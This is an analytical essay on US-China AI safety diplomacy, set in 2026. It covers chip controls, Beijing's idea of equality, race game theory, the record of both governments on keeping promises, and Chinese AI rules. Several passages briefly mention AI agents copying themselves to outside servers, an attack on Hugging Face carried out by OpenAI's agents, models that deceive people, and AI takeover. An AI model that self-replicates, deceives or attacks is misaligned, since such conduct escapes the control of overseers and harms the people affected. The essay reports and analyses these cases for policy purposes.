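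Bauschard shares the fear expressed in the Cairo Review essay that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it thought the United States was about to win, and argues that Chinese leaders could see a large American lead as "a closing window".

Chip controls also affect how Beijing views the offer of talks. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked in September what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricts China's access to computing power. Sheehan's answer would be an exchange that helps each side for its own reasons. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admits that China's cooperation is needed while trying to widen the American lead over China. George Chen of the Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told The Straits Times that Beijing sees this wish to widen the lead as the main problem, but he still expected cooperation on some common interests.

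The nuclear precedent gives the lead theory little support. In 1946 the United States alone had atomic weapons and proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly comparable. One case cannot settle the matter, and governments can count missiles much more easily than they can measure an AI model. But the precedent suggests that the weaker side may prefer to catch up before negotiating.

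Export controls may also become less effective as a means of pressure if China builds its own chip supply or decides to do without American chips. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200 chips because China was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was "probably many years behind".

Beijing would probably prefer a limit on pace that slowed the United States more than China, but Trump's first condition rules that out. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading", he said in September. China has so far accepted an incident channel and a general promise of human control, neither of which affects the American lead. It is unknown whether China would accept a limit on pace that preserved that lead, because Washington has not publicly proposed one.

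## The case for cooperation between equals

Trump's first condition for cooperation is that the United States stays ahead. The Chinese government rejects that starting point and argues, on the basis of China's rights and standing, that the two countries should deal with each other as equals. Many scientists and some analysts also think neither country should put the rivalry first, because they believe advanced AI threatens both so seriously that the rivalry matters less. A reader can accept the scientists' argument without accepting any of Beijing's.

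### What Beijing means by equality

Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Chinese officials still repeat its main points. In it, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs claims "equal rights to develop and use AI" for all countries, whatever their size, strength or "social system". "Social system" covers one-party rule, so the ministry is saying a country's form of government is no reason to deny it technology. The ministry also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain.

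The ministry issued the Initiative one day after the US Commerce Department announced tighter limits on sales of Nvidia chips to China, as International Business Times reported. Officials almost certainly drafted it before that announcement, but the first broad American controls were already a year old, and the supply chain passage clearly refers to measures of that kind. ChinaTalk's *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance* points out that the Initiative borrows British and American language about testing models and managing risk, while also protecting China's sovereignty and access to AI. Western governments could have signed the part on testing and risk, but Washington would have had to give up its chip policy to sign the rest.

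Beijing also wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. Every country has one vote in the General Assembly, and most members are developing countries with no frontier model, so the United States and a few allies could not write the rules there by themselves. Countries also do not have to hold elections to be members.

Xi restated these principles in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, at China's main annual AI conference. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He asked governments to keep AI "always under human control" and, in the next sentence, to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above others'. His practical offers were for developing countries and included 5,000 training places over five years and a new cooperation organisation,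 WAICO.

The day before, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian had said that China opposes "drawing lines along ideological difference and conducting technological blockade", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026). A state television reporter then asked about a study of Chinese and Russian authoritarian influence by the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation that Congress funds. Lin called the study "riddled with lies" and accused the foundation of subversion, but did not respond to any specific finding. Respect for political systems, as Beijing uses the idea, therefore rules out criticism of censorship and surveillance.

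Beijing does not always follow its own rule against coercive measures. By May 2025 it had retaliated against American controls by banning some exports of critical minerals and rare earths, according to The Cairo Review.

### "Safety" and the blockade

Beijing's main complaint is that Washington uses safety to justify restrictions meant to hold China back. Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, another Foreign Ministry spokesman, urged the United States in April to stop "technological coercion". He was responding to American accusations that China had taken AI laboratories' intellectual property.

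The most detailed Chinese conditions for the 2026 talks came from Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. Officials often use it to signal policy, though its posts do not bind the government. On 30 August the account demanded that the United States prove its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" talks, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). It also wanted the two sides to jointly distinguish genuine security threats from "mere technological competition". Otherwise, it argued, safety limits set by Americans would become the world's default rules.

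The complaint has some basis. Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from its services on national security grounds, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Chinese officials fear attacks using its Mythos model while they cannot get the model for ordinary purposes. This puts a Chinese bank that wants to find flaws in its own software at a disadvantage. But the line that Yuyuantantian asks for is very hard to draw, because a model that finds flaws is both a commercial product and a weapon. If the two governments had to agree on that line before talking, they might never start.

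They did start, three weeks later. In most cases Beijing has gone ahead with talks although Washington had not met its demands.

| Chinese demand | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The same safety, disclosure and audit rules for American companies before "substantive" talks | Yuyuantantian, 30 August 2026 | Federal testing stayed voluntary; the two sides held their AI dialogue on 20 September |
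| No "technological blockade" | Foreign Ministry, 16 July 2026 | Washington tightened the chip rules on 16 November; Xi met Trump three days later |
| A central role for the United Nations | Foreign Ministry, 28 September 2026 | The dialogue and the incident channel involve only the two countries |
| No discrimination between political systems | Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Washington has not asked for political change, but still restricts chips |

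Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that when Guo demanded a UN role in September, he also called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone. He asked for respect, fairness and reciprocity, but did not make the talks depend on the United Nations.

Taken literally, Beijing's idea of equality would require an end to the export controls. Beijing has nevertheless accepted talks without that, probably because it gives up little by talking. Julian Gewirtz, a former Biden official, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave American proposals on AI safety "the cold shoulder" and then gradually came to see no major downside to discussing them. Beijing would give up far more by opening a laboratory to foreign inspectors, and might insist on concessions over chips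 in return. Washington rejected that trade in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment analysis from May 2026.

### Why Beijing refuses to slow down

Two days after Amodei called for slower development, Guo warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He said all parties should promote "open and inclusive development".

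Beijing acknowledged that AI is dangerous. That same weekend, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six principal risks, including a threat to the political regime (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). In November, the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, but did not call for slowing down (jacquesthibs 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*).

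Guo did not explain his reasons in detail, but an obvious one is that China would be agreeing to stay second. Amodei wanted a slowdown together with tighter chip controls and a longer American lead. A slowdown that left China room to catch up might get a different answer.

Chinese state media do print the opposite view. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry", is an interview in which Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argues that safety should come first. An editor's note says the views are not necessarily the newspaper's.

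Beijing also has limits on what it will trade. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, interprets Chen's essay to mean that Beijing will never exchange "data sovereignty and political security" for international safety agreements. According to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), Gao thinks Beijing approached the September talks as a matter of rivalry and did not see AI safety as a shared humanitarian mission. This is one scholar's interpretation, but it fits the way Xi paired human control of AI with a complaint about national security.

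### The CICIR proposal

The most concrete Chinese plan for the dialogue comes from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to Chen's ministry. Days after the Washington summit, Liu Chong, who directs a centre for technology and strategy at CICIR, proposed that the two countries first agree on a common language for AI risk. The South China Morning Post reported the proposal, and 최 summarises it for the Korean news agency Newspim in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*.

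Liu wants shared answers to three questions: how much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous autonomy, which model behaviours count as security incidents, and how much the risk must grow before a developer should slow or stop training. Liu thinks AI changes too quickly for fixed "red lines" and wants the two governments to strengthen or relax their response as the danger changes.

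If an agent copies itself to another server during a test, it has either broken a fixed red line or not. Under Liu's scheme, officials might record a copy that stayed inside a sealed test network, but report one that reached the open internet to the other government. If later versions of the model kept copying themselves, the developer might have to stop training. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary defines terms, but Liu would attach actions to them, and the incident channel lacks thresholds of this kind.

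The third question is the most surprising, since Beijing rejects calls to slow down. The two positions are compatible, because Liu means a pause triggered by a particular danger, while Amodei wants limits on the general pace. A triggered pause would stop whichever company had the problem, Chinese or American, without settling who leads.

Liu says the two countries need not share core technology or model parameters, or adopt the same industrial policy, and wants the risk talks to continue even if the technology contest gets worse. This is close to Sheehan's approach. But Liu also argues that American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks, because most of their best models are closed. China would gain from this because American companies would have to describe the weaknesses of systems that Chinese companies cannot inspect, while anyone can already download and examine Chinese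 open-weight models for weaknesses.

It is unclear how much influence the proposal has. CICIR's connection to the Ministry of State Security makes it unlikely that Liu's ideas offend anyone important, but neither government has publicly adopted them. Chinese officials had not published an agenda when Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) in early September. She complains that this left the United States to shape most of the proposed topics.

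### The scientists' argument

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to today's AI, compares the situation with the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union opposed each other on almost everything but cooperated to prevent a global nuclear war, because neither wanted one. Hinton says that no country today wants AI to take over. CCTV News broadcast the remark in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme that praised the new incident channel. Chinese state television evidently finds the argument useful, but it doesn't imply that the United States should sell China chips.

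Chinese scientists make similar arguments. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites Andrew Yao's warnings about "existential risks" from models that deceive people. It also reports that Zeng Yi, at a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, said scientists have no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe. MIRI, an American institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, collected these statements to show that China is willing to coordinate, so they are not a fair sample of Chinese opinion. Yao and Yoshua Bengio have also signed the red lines of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which would apply to every developer regardless of who leads.

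Alvin Graylin, a technology entrepreneur, emphasises the costs of the contest more than the risk of takeover. A study Graylin co-wrote concluded that nobody can win an AI arms race but that it already has many losers, according to The Cairo Review. The losers include chip companies cut off from Chinese customers and manufacturers short of rare earths.

Most of these positions rest on an argument about racing. Safety work takes time. If an American developer fears that a Chinese rival will skip some of it, the American is tempted to skip some too, and the Chinese developer reasons the same way. If both skip it, neither gains on the other and both run a greater risk of an accident, so each would be better off if both had been careful.

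Whether the United States and China can escape a race depends on what each would do if it knew the other was being careful. If each would still race ahead to win, promises mean little without enforcement. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and critics such as David Sacks in effect assume it. If both think a reckless victory is too dangerous to be worth having, each needs only reassurance that the other is being careful too. Hinton's comparison fits this second case, known as an assurance game.

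Both descriptions are probably right, but about different dangers. Neither government has much temptation to cheat on an agreement to keep AI-made pathogens away from criminals. The temptation is greater with a model that speeds up its own improvement, because the government that had it first might expect to dominate the other.

Some of the fear may also rest on poor information. The Carnegie analysis notes that Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the results similar to his company's. An agreement with Beijing would still not end the race, because Anthropic and OpenAI are also racing each other.

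### If one side is clearly ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of a race between teams to build AI. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0, where a team does not mind losing to a safe rival, to 1, where it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

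Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by an amount *d*. To overtake a leader that has chosen safety *s*, the rival must cut its own safety to just under *s* − *d*, which makes its prize worth about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. It will stay behind as long as *s* − *d* is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as *d*/*e* without being overtaken, or complete safety once its lead is as large as the enmity.

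| Lead (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

Amodei is right that the race argument weakens as the lead grows, because a leader far enough ahead can be careful without anyone's agreement. But halving the enmity helps exactly as much as doubling the lead. If export controls doubled both the American lead and Beijing's fear of losing, as in the last row, they would make nobody safer.

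The numbers are only illustrative, and nobody can measure *e*. The model also assumes that the leader wants to spend its lead on safety, which Trump has refused to do. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. This is a reason for caution about using the dialogue to compare progress, rather than to exchange safety methods.

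The two sides disagree about how far ahead the United States is. Bessent said in May that the Chinese were "substantially behind us", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Li Yan, who runs CICIR's institute for technology and cyber security, describes the two countries as running side by side at the front in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*. The benchmark scores support Bessent, but Beijing acts on its own estimate. McGuire told a panel that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. That belief gives Beijing a reason to race, however large the gap really is.

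Bessent draws the opposite conclusion from the lead, which he said was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Chinese anxiety about Mythos gives his claim some support. But Beijing also agreed to talks in 2023, before Mythos existed, and Gewirtz attributes the change in 2026 mainly to Washington, where Mythos's abilities had alarmed officials who used to mock AI safety.

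The United States and China would have reason to cooperate on misuse even if one of them had a very large lead. A developer two years behind can still release a model that helps a terrorist. Defenders may also need help from the country that is behind. Xiao writes that an open-source Chinese model from the company Z.ai helped contain the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

### Trust as a condition or a result

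Some of the difficulty may come from different ideas of trust. Xiao (2026) argues in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency gradually build trust, while Chinese diplomats more often treat it as a precondition for cooperation. If that is right, the usual American proposal to start with small technical exchanges looks to Beijing like doing things in the wrong order.

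Xiao cites no evidence for the contrast, and the record is mixed. Some evidence supports the contrast: China broke off nuclear arms control talks over American arms transfers to Taiwan, and Yuyuantantian wanted proof of American good faith before substantive discussion. In the September essay, Xiao similarly argues that progress depends on "a minimum level of mutual confidence" and advises against new sanctions just before a dialogue.

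Beijing came to the New York talks despite new American accusations of distillation. Liu wants to start with shared terms and let trust grow from them, which is supposedly the Western method. Xiao similarly suggests that emergency contact points could serve as a first confidence-building measure. Another essay from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy calls AI safety one of the few areas where engagement is still possible although trust has weakened. Americans can also put trust first, as Senator Blumenthal did in May.

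How much each side would have to reveal explains the pattern better than culture does. A hotline requires little openness, and both governments accepted one during a quarrel. Joint testing or inspection would show a rival where a country's systems are weak, and the country that is behind has more reason to fear that. Jeannette Chu's remark about finding weaknesses to exploit would give a Chinese official enough reason to ask for assurances first, even without a special theory of trust.

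## Would either government keep its promises?

People who agree that advanced AI is dangerous still disagree about trust. David Sacks sees no point in limits that Beijing could secretly ignore, while Matt Sheehan designed his plan so that neither side has to trust the other. Beijing also doubts American promises, because the next president may abandon them. Political scientists have argued since the 1990s over whether democracies keep their promises better than autocracies, and Washington and Beijing have made each other enough promises to test the theories.

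### Why elected leaders might be more believable

The standard argument is that elected leaders lose support at home when they go back on their word. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, called this loss "audience costs" and modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance. Each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment, and the audience costs of backing down grow the longer the public confrontation lasts.

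Fearon expected democratic leaders to lose more support than authoritarian leaders when they back down from public threats, and concluded that democracies can signal their intentions more credibly. Suppose a leader would lose 10 points of support by going to war, and each week of public threats adds 2 points to the loss from backing down. After five weeks, the leader would lose as much by backing down as by fighting, so the rival has to take the threat seriously. If each week adds only half a point, the leader needs 20 weeks to become equally committed.

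The theory is about threats, and it extends to promises only if voters notice and object when a president breaks an agreement. They might not object if the agreement is with China, because members of both parties want a harder line on technology. A president who abandoned an AI agreement with Beijing could even gain votes. Trump let Biden's AI dialogue with China lapse in 2025 without visible political damage.

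In *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, Leeds (1999) used game theory to predict that a democracy and an autocracy would cooperate less readily than two democracies or two autocracies, because leaders in the two systems differ in how well they can commit themselves, survive a policy failure and adjust when circumstances change. Records of events between countries from 1948 to 1978, taken from a database called COPDAB, fitted the prediction. This is discouraging for the United States and China, but the records end before the two countries had full diplomatic relations. They also measure how much countries cooperated rather than whether they kept specific promises.

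### Autocrats who also pay

Weeks (2008) replied in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that most autocrats answer to somebody too. Leaders face audience costs for backing down if people at home can act together to punish them, if those people disapprove of the retreat, and if foreigners can see that they have this power. In a one-party state, those people may be the politburo. Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after securing the support of the secret police, which he did not control, and nearly all of them kept their posts. Under a ruler like Saddam Hussein, who controlled both the police and appointments, a similar plot would have been nearly suicidal.

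Weeks tested the idea on military disputes between 1946 and 1999 by measuring how often the threatened country answered with military action, since targets should resist less often when they believe the threat. Democracies met less resistance than autocracies as a group, but their advantage over one-party states disappeared once Weeks separated the types of autocracy. After allowing for factors such as military power and geography, Weeks estimated the chance of resistance at about 27 per cent for threats from a democracy, about the same for a one-party state, and 48 per cent for a "personalist" regime, in which one leader controls the security services and hands out the top jobs.

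Chyzh (2014), in *Can You Trust a Dictator*, found little or no difference between democracies and most autocracies in signing treaties or complying with them. The exception was "bossism", Chyzh's term for a party-based regime that one leader dominates. These regimes sign more agreements than democracies do but comply with fewer of them. According to the book chapter *Democracies and Autocracies in Regional Integration*, Mattes and Rodríguez (2014) found that autocracies with stronger institutions tend to cooperate internationally, while those with weaker ones do not.

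Much therefore depends on what kind of autocracy China is. In 1999, when Weeks's data end, China's leaders ruled more collectively and were beginning to retire on a rough schedule. In 2018 China abolished the limit on presidential terms, and in 2022 Xi took a third term as party leader. He has also purged senior generals, including two former defence ministers. But China still has a politburo, a party organisation that reaches into every ministry, and millions of officials whose careers do not depend on knowing Xi. It has features of both types, and Xi's rule has moved it closer to the type Chyzh found untrustworthy.

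Chyzh found that governments of every type comply less when their partner is a boss, so if Xi is a boss in Chyzh's sense, the theory would also predict more American cheating.

Two further studies suggest that interests matter at least as much as institutions. Tarlea and Weiler (2025), in *What Drives International Cooperation*, analysed 1,567 documents from world trade negotiations between 2000 and 2012. Democracies were more likely to take common positions with other countries only if they traded heavily with them, and this included autocracies. The United States and China trade heavily, though taking the same side in a negotiation is easier than keeping a promise that requires sacrifice. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that when a leader faces no real electoral check, wanting to cooperate matters more than being able to win domestic support for a deal. On that view,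 Xi would keep a promise for as long as he wanted its benefits.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

The nearest precedent for an AI agreement is the promise on hacking that Xi and President Barack Obama made in September 2015, which covered digital technology, bound both governments and was hard to check. They agreed that "neither country's government will conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also promised to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with hacking cases, and set up a twice-yearly high-level dialogue to review the responses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

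The pledge still allowed a lot of spying. Hackers who copied a jet engine design for China's air force would not have broken it, nor would those who had recently taken the personnel records of more than 20 million people from the US government. Anyone accusing Beijing of breaking the pledge had to show both what the hackers took and why. Kimmel, the former diplomat, calls the agreement "short-lived and unenforceable", because neither side trusts the other to judge "intent".

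The 2015 understanding on cyber theft also required much more of China than of the United States. When Obama announced it, he said that his government did not hack for commercial gain at all, according to the transcript from the USC US-China Institute. China had to give up something useful, largely in return for avoiding punishment. Spetalnick and Martina (2015), in *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*, report that Obama threatened sanctions on Chinese hackers who carried on.

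Chinese hacking did fall. The security company FireEye counted more than 70 successful Chinese intrusions in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports that in June 2016 American security executives and government advisers thought Beijing seemed to be keeping its word.

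It is unclear how much of the fall the pledge caused, since the decline had begun more than a year earlier. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that FireEye's researchers attributed the decline to several political and diplomatic factors, and that FireEye's Will Glass said the Chinese were "recalculating" rather than giving up. The United States had charged five Chinese army hackers with commercial espionage in May 2014. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that John Carlin, the former head of the Justice Department's national security division, credited those charges with much of the decline. Still, the count fell by less than half in the 15 months to July 2015 and by almost nine-tenths in the next ten months, so the pledge may have sped up a change already under way.

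FireEye's *Red Line Drawn* (2016) reports that 13 suspected Chinese groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between late 2015 and mid-2016. Some of those break-ins may have been ordinary espionage, which the pledge allowed. FireEye could also count only the intrusions it detected, so the drop in its count may be partly due to hackers hiding better.

In 2018 American officials openly accused China of breaking the pledge. That December the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with stealing business secrets over more than a decade in association with the Ministry of State Security. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said their activity violated China's commitment, and Beijing denied the charges. By then the two countries were in a trade war, which gave Washington a motive to accuse China. Beijing also had less to lose by breaking the pledge,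 because American tariffs already covered much of its trade.

By the time the accusations came, the dialogue that was supposed to review the pledge had also lapsed, and the two governments had no working forum in which to press them. The dialogue met three times under Obama. The Trump administration replaced it with one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met once, in October 2017.

Beijing's record on trade is no better. In January 2020 it signed a deal to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years, and it fell far short. The pandemic began within weeks of the signing, which excuses part of the shortfall, but Chinese purchases were still well below target in the second year.

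### Suspended talks and an unanswered call

China has repeatedly stopped talking to the United States to punish it. Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Beijing, which claims the island, responded by suspending military talks, police cooperation and climate negotiations. Kimmel notes that contact also shrank after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001.

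The channels reopened at different times. Climate talks resumed within months, after Biden and Xi met in November 2022. Navy and air force officers did not resume their meetings on safety at sea, held under a 1998 agreement, until April 2024. They have met twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

These meetings deal with practical matters such as how close a fighter may fly to a patrol plane. In 2026 the officers met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November, the same week as the Shenzhen summit, and agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times. Holding meetings does not guarantee safe flying, however. In October 2023, while the talks were suspended, the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts in two years, more than in the previous decade. It reported fewer after Biden and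 Xi met the following month.

In February 2023, just after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin on the military telephone line. China's Defence Ministry said the shooting had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation. American officials believe such a line is for times when relations are bad, but Beijing treated the call as a courtesy that Washington had forfeited.

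China has taken crisis calls at other times. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and again in January 2021 to reassure him that the United States was not about to attack. Chinese commanders had a reason to answer because they were worried about an attack. In 2023 they had little to gain from hearing American complaints about a Chinese balloon.

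Washington also puts off talks. In the same month, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing because of the balloon. Postponing a visit or suspending talks does not break a promise in the way that stealing trade secrets does.

### Washington's promises, seen from Beijing

The September 2015 summit allows a comparison because Obama made a promise there too. Spetalnick and Martina report that he and Xi set out new steps to meet earlier pledges to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Obama's side relied heavily on the Clean Power Plan, which set limits on pollution from power stations. The Supreme Court put the plan on hold five months after the summit. In June 2017 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. Biden rejoined it in 2021, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025. The American side of the summit's bargain therefore collapsed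 before Washington openly accused China of breaking its side.

China was also a party to the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018, although international inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. China's Foreign Ministry has complained for years about American withdrawals from international agreements.

American AI policy has changed just as quickly. Besides the changes that ended the Geneva channel and Biden's order on AI safety, Washington also reversed itself on chips. Biden's officials issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, and the Trump administration cancelled it in May before it took effect. The Trump administration also stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China in April, then allowed the sales again in July. Some of these reversals helped China, but a Chinese official deciding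 whether to accept a limit in exchange for an American one would have to wonder how long the American limit would last.

Over a longer period, democracies have changed foreign policy less than other countries when new leaders took office. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, examined alliances, trade, sanctions and United Nations votes between 1918 and 2018. They attribute the difference to democracies' rules for choosing leaders and making policy, which limit how much a new leader can change. Leeds said that Trump's changes and Britain's departure from the European Union might be exceptions, according to Rice University's *New Rice book*.

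That study compares countries when their leaders change, and China's leader has not changed since 2012. The United States has changed presidents three times since then, each time to one from the other party. In practice, China's leadership has been more stable, but that stability depends on Xi Jinping, who is 73. Nobody knows whether his successor would honour his promises.

The United States can make a promise last longer by putting it in a treaty, which two-thirds of the Senate must approve. A president can still leave a treaty, as George W. Bush did in 2002 with the one limiting missile defences, but the Senate vote shows other countries that both parties support it. Obama did not submit the Paris agreement or the Iran deal to the Senate. None of the American understandings with China on AI is a treaty, so a new president could quickly drop them, and opposition in Congress makes a treaty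 very unlikely.

### Which promises last

The table compares promises by what they cost to keep and how easily the other side could see a breach.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Could the other side see a breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both: meetings on safety at sea (1998) | Small | Yes | China suspended them in 2022; they resumed in 2024 |
| Both: military telephone line (2008) | Small, except during a quarrel | Yes, at once | China refused the call in 2023 |
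| China: no state hacking for companies (2015) | Loss of a cheap source of technology | Sometimes, but rarely the motive | Hacking fell; Washington alleged breaches in 2018 |
| United States: cuts in emissions (2015) | High for coal and power companies | Yes | Trump dropped it in 2017 |
| China: extra American imports (2020) | High | Yes, in trade figures | China fell far short |
| Both: human control of nuclear launches (2024) | None beyond existing American policy | Hardly | No known breach |
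| Both: official AI dialogue (2024) | Small | Yes | Lapsed in 2025; the two sides began a new one in 2026 |

The sacrifice each promise required explains these results better than political system does. The United States and China both abandoned promises that required large sacrifices. Both also let undemanding arrangements lapse for political reasons and then revived them. Breaches of the trade and climate promises were visible, but that did not prevent them. The nuclear pledge has survived, but it required no sacrifice from Washington.

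Seven cases are too few to settle a general question about democracy, and several of them are ambiguous. Nearly all of them also come from a period of worsening relations, when any two governments would have kept fewer promises.

The political system does affect how a government breaks its promises. American withdrawals come from elections, court rulings and public announcements, so Beijing learns of them and can stop complying too. China's leadership can close half a dozen channels overnight, and it denied the hacking charges. A secret breach does more harm than an open withdrawal because the other country keeps complying. The critics are right to worry most about secret breaches, and the American record is no reason to dismiss that worry.

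The record gives the most reason to doubt promises to accept a limit on the pace of AI development, which would be burdensome and hard to check. It gives much less reason to doubt a promise to keep dangerous biological instructions away from terrorists. The chapter on regional organisations similarly concludes that agreements among autocracies are likely to be credible when they bring real gains, cover a narrow subject and cannot easily expand.

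The incident channel is harder to judge, because it is easy to maintain but could go unanswered in a quarrel, as the military line did. Washington and Moscow reduced that problem by sending test messages over their hotline every hour, which made answering routine and meant either side would notice a silence at once. The United States and China have not announced any similar tests for AI alerts.

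## Do the two governments fear the same dangers?

An alert about a dangerous AI incident is useful only if the government that receives it would also consider the incident dangerous. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for the reliability of machines, the protection of networks from hackers and the protection of the state from subversion. Critics of cooperation suspect that "AI safety" in Beijing mostly means protecting the state. They are largely right about China's binding rules, which mainly govern what chatbots may tell the public. But Chinese regulators have also written more and more, in non-binding documents, about the dangers that worry American researchers.

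### What Chinese law requires

China's central text on generative AI is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. The services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites the subversion of state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. The same article bans obscenity and ethnic hatred, and others protect privacy and intellectual property, so the measures protect users as well as the party.

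In China, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Officials can also inspect the training data. Because the requirement is based on political influence, a model's skill at hacking or biology does not by itself bring a service under it.

TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, sets the technical detail. Its 2024 standard for generative AI requires a company to have at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95 per cent of them. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and national heroes, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. A developer therefore cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics. The standard is formally a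 recommendation, but companies follow it to get through the filing process.

TC260's standard also mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The first national standards on AI security followed in 2025. They covered current harms but not the dangers of frontier models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

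Because the Measures regulate services, they apply to some dangerous models late or not at all. They do not cover a company that trains a powerful model and uses it only in its own laboratory. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as serving the public either, although Chinese companies release many of their best models that way.

Newer binding rules are less political. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a regulation that forbids companies to offer children virtual partners or family members. It is meant to protect people from AI. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that regulators have also begun drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents, which Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, expects to be the first of its kind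 in the world.

### The AI Safety Governance Frameworks

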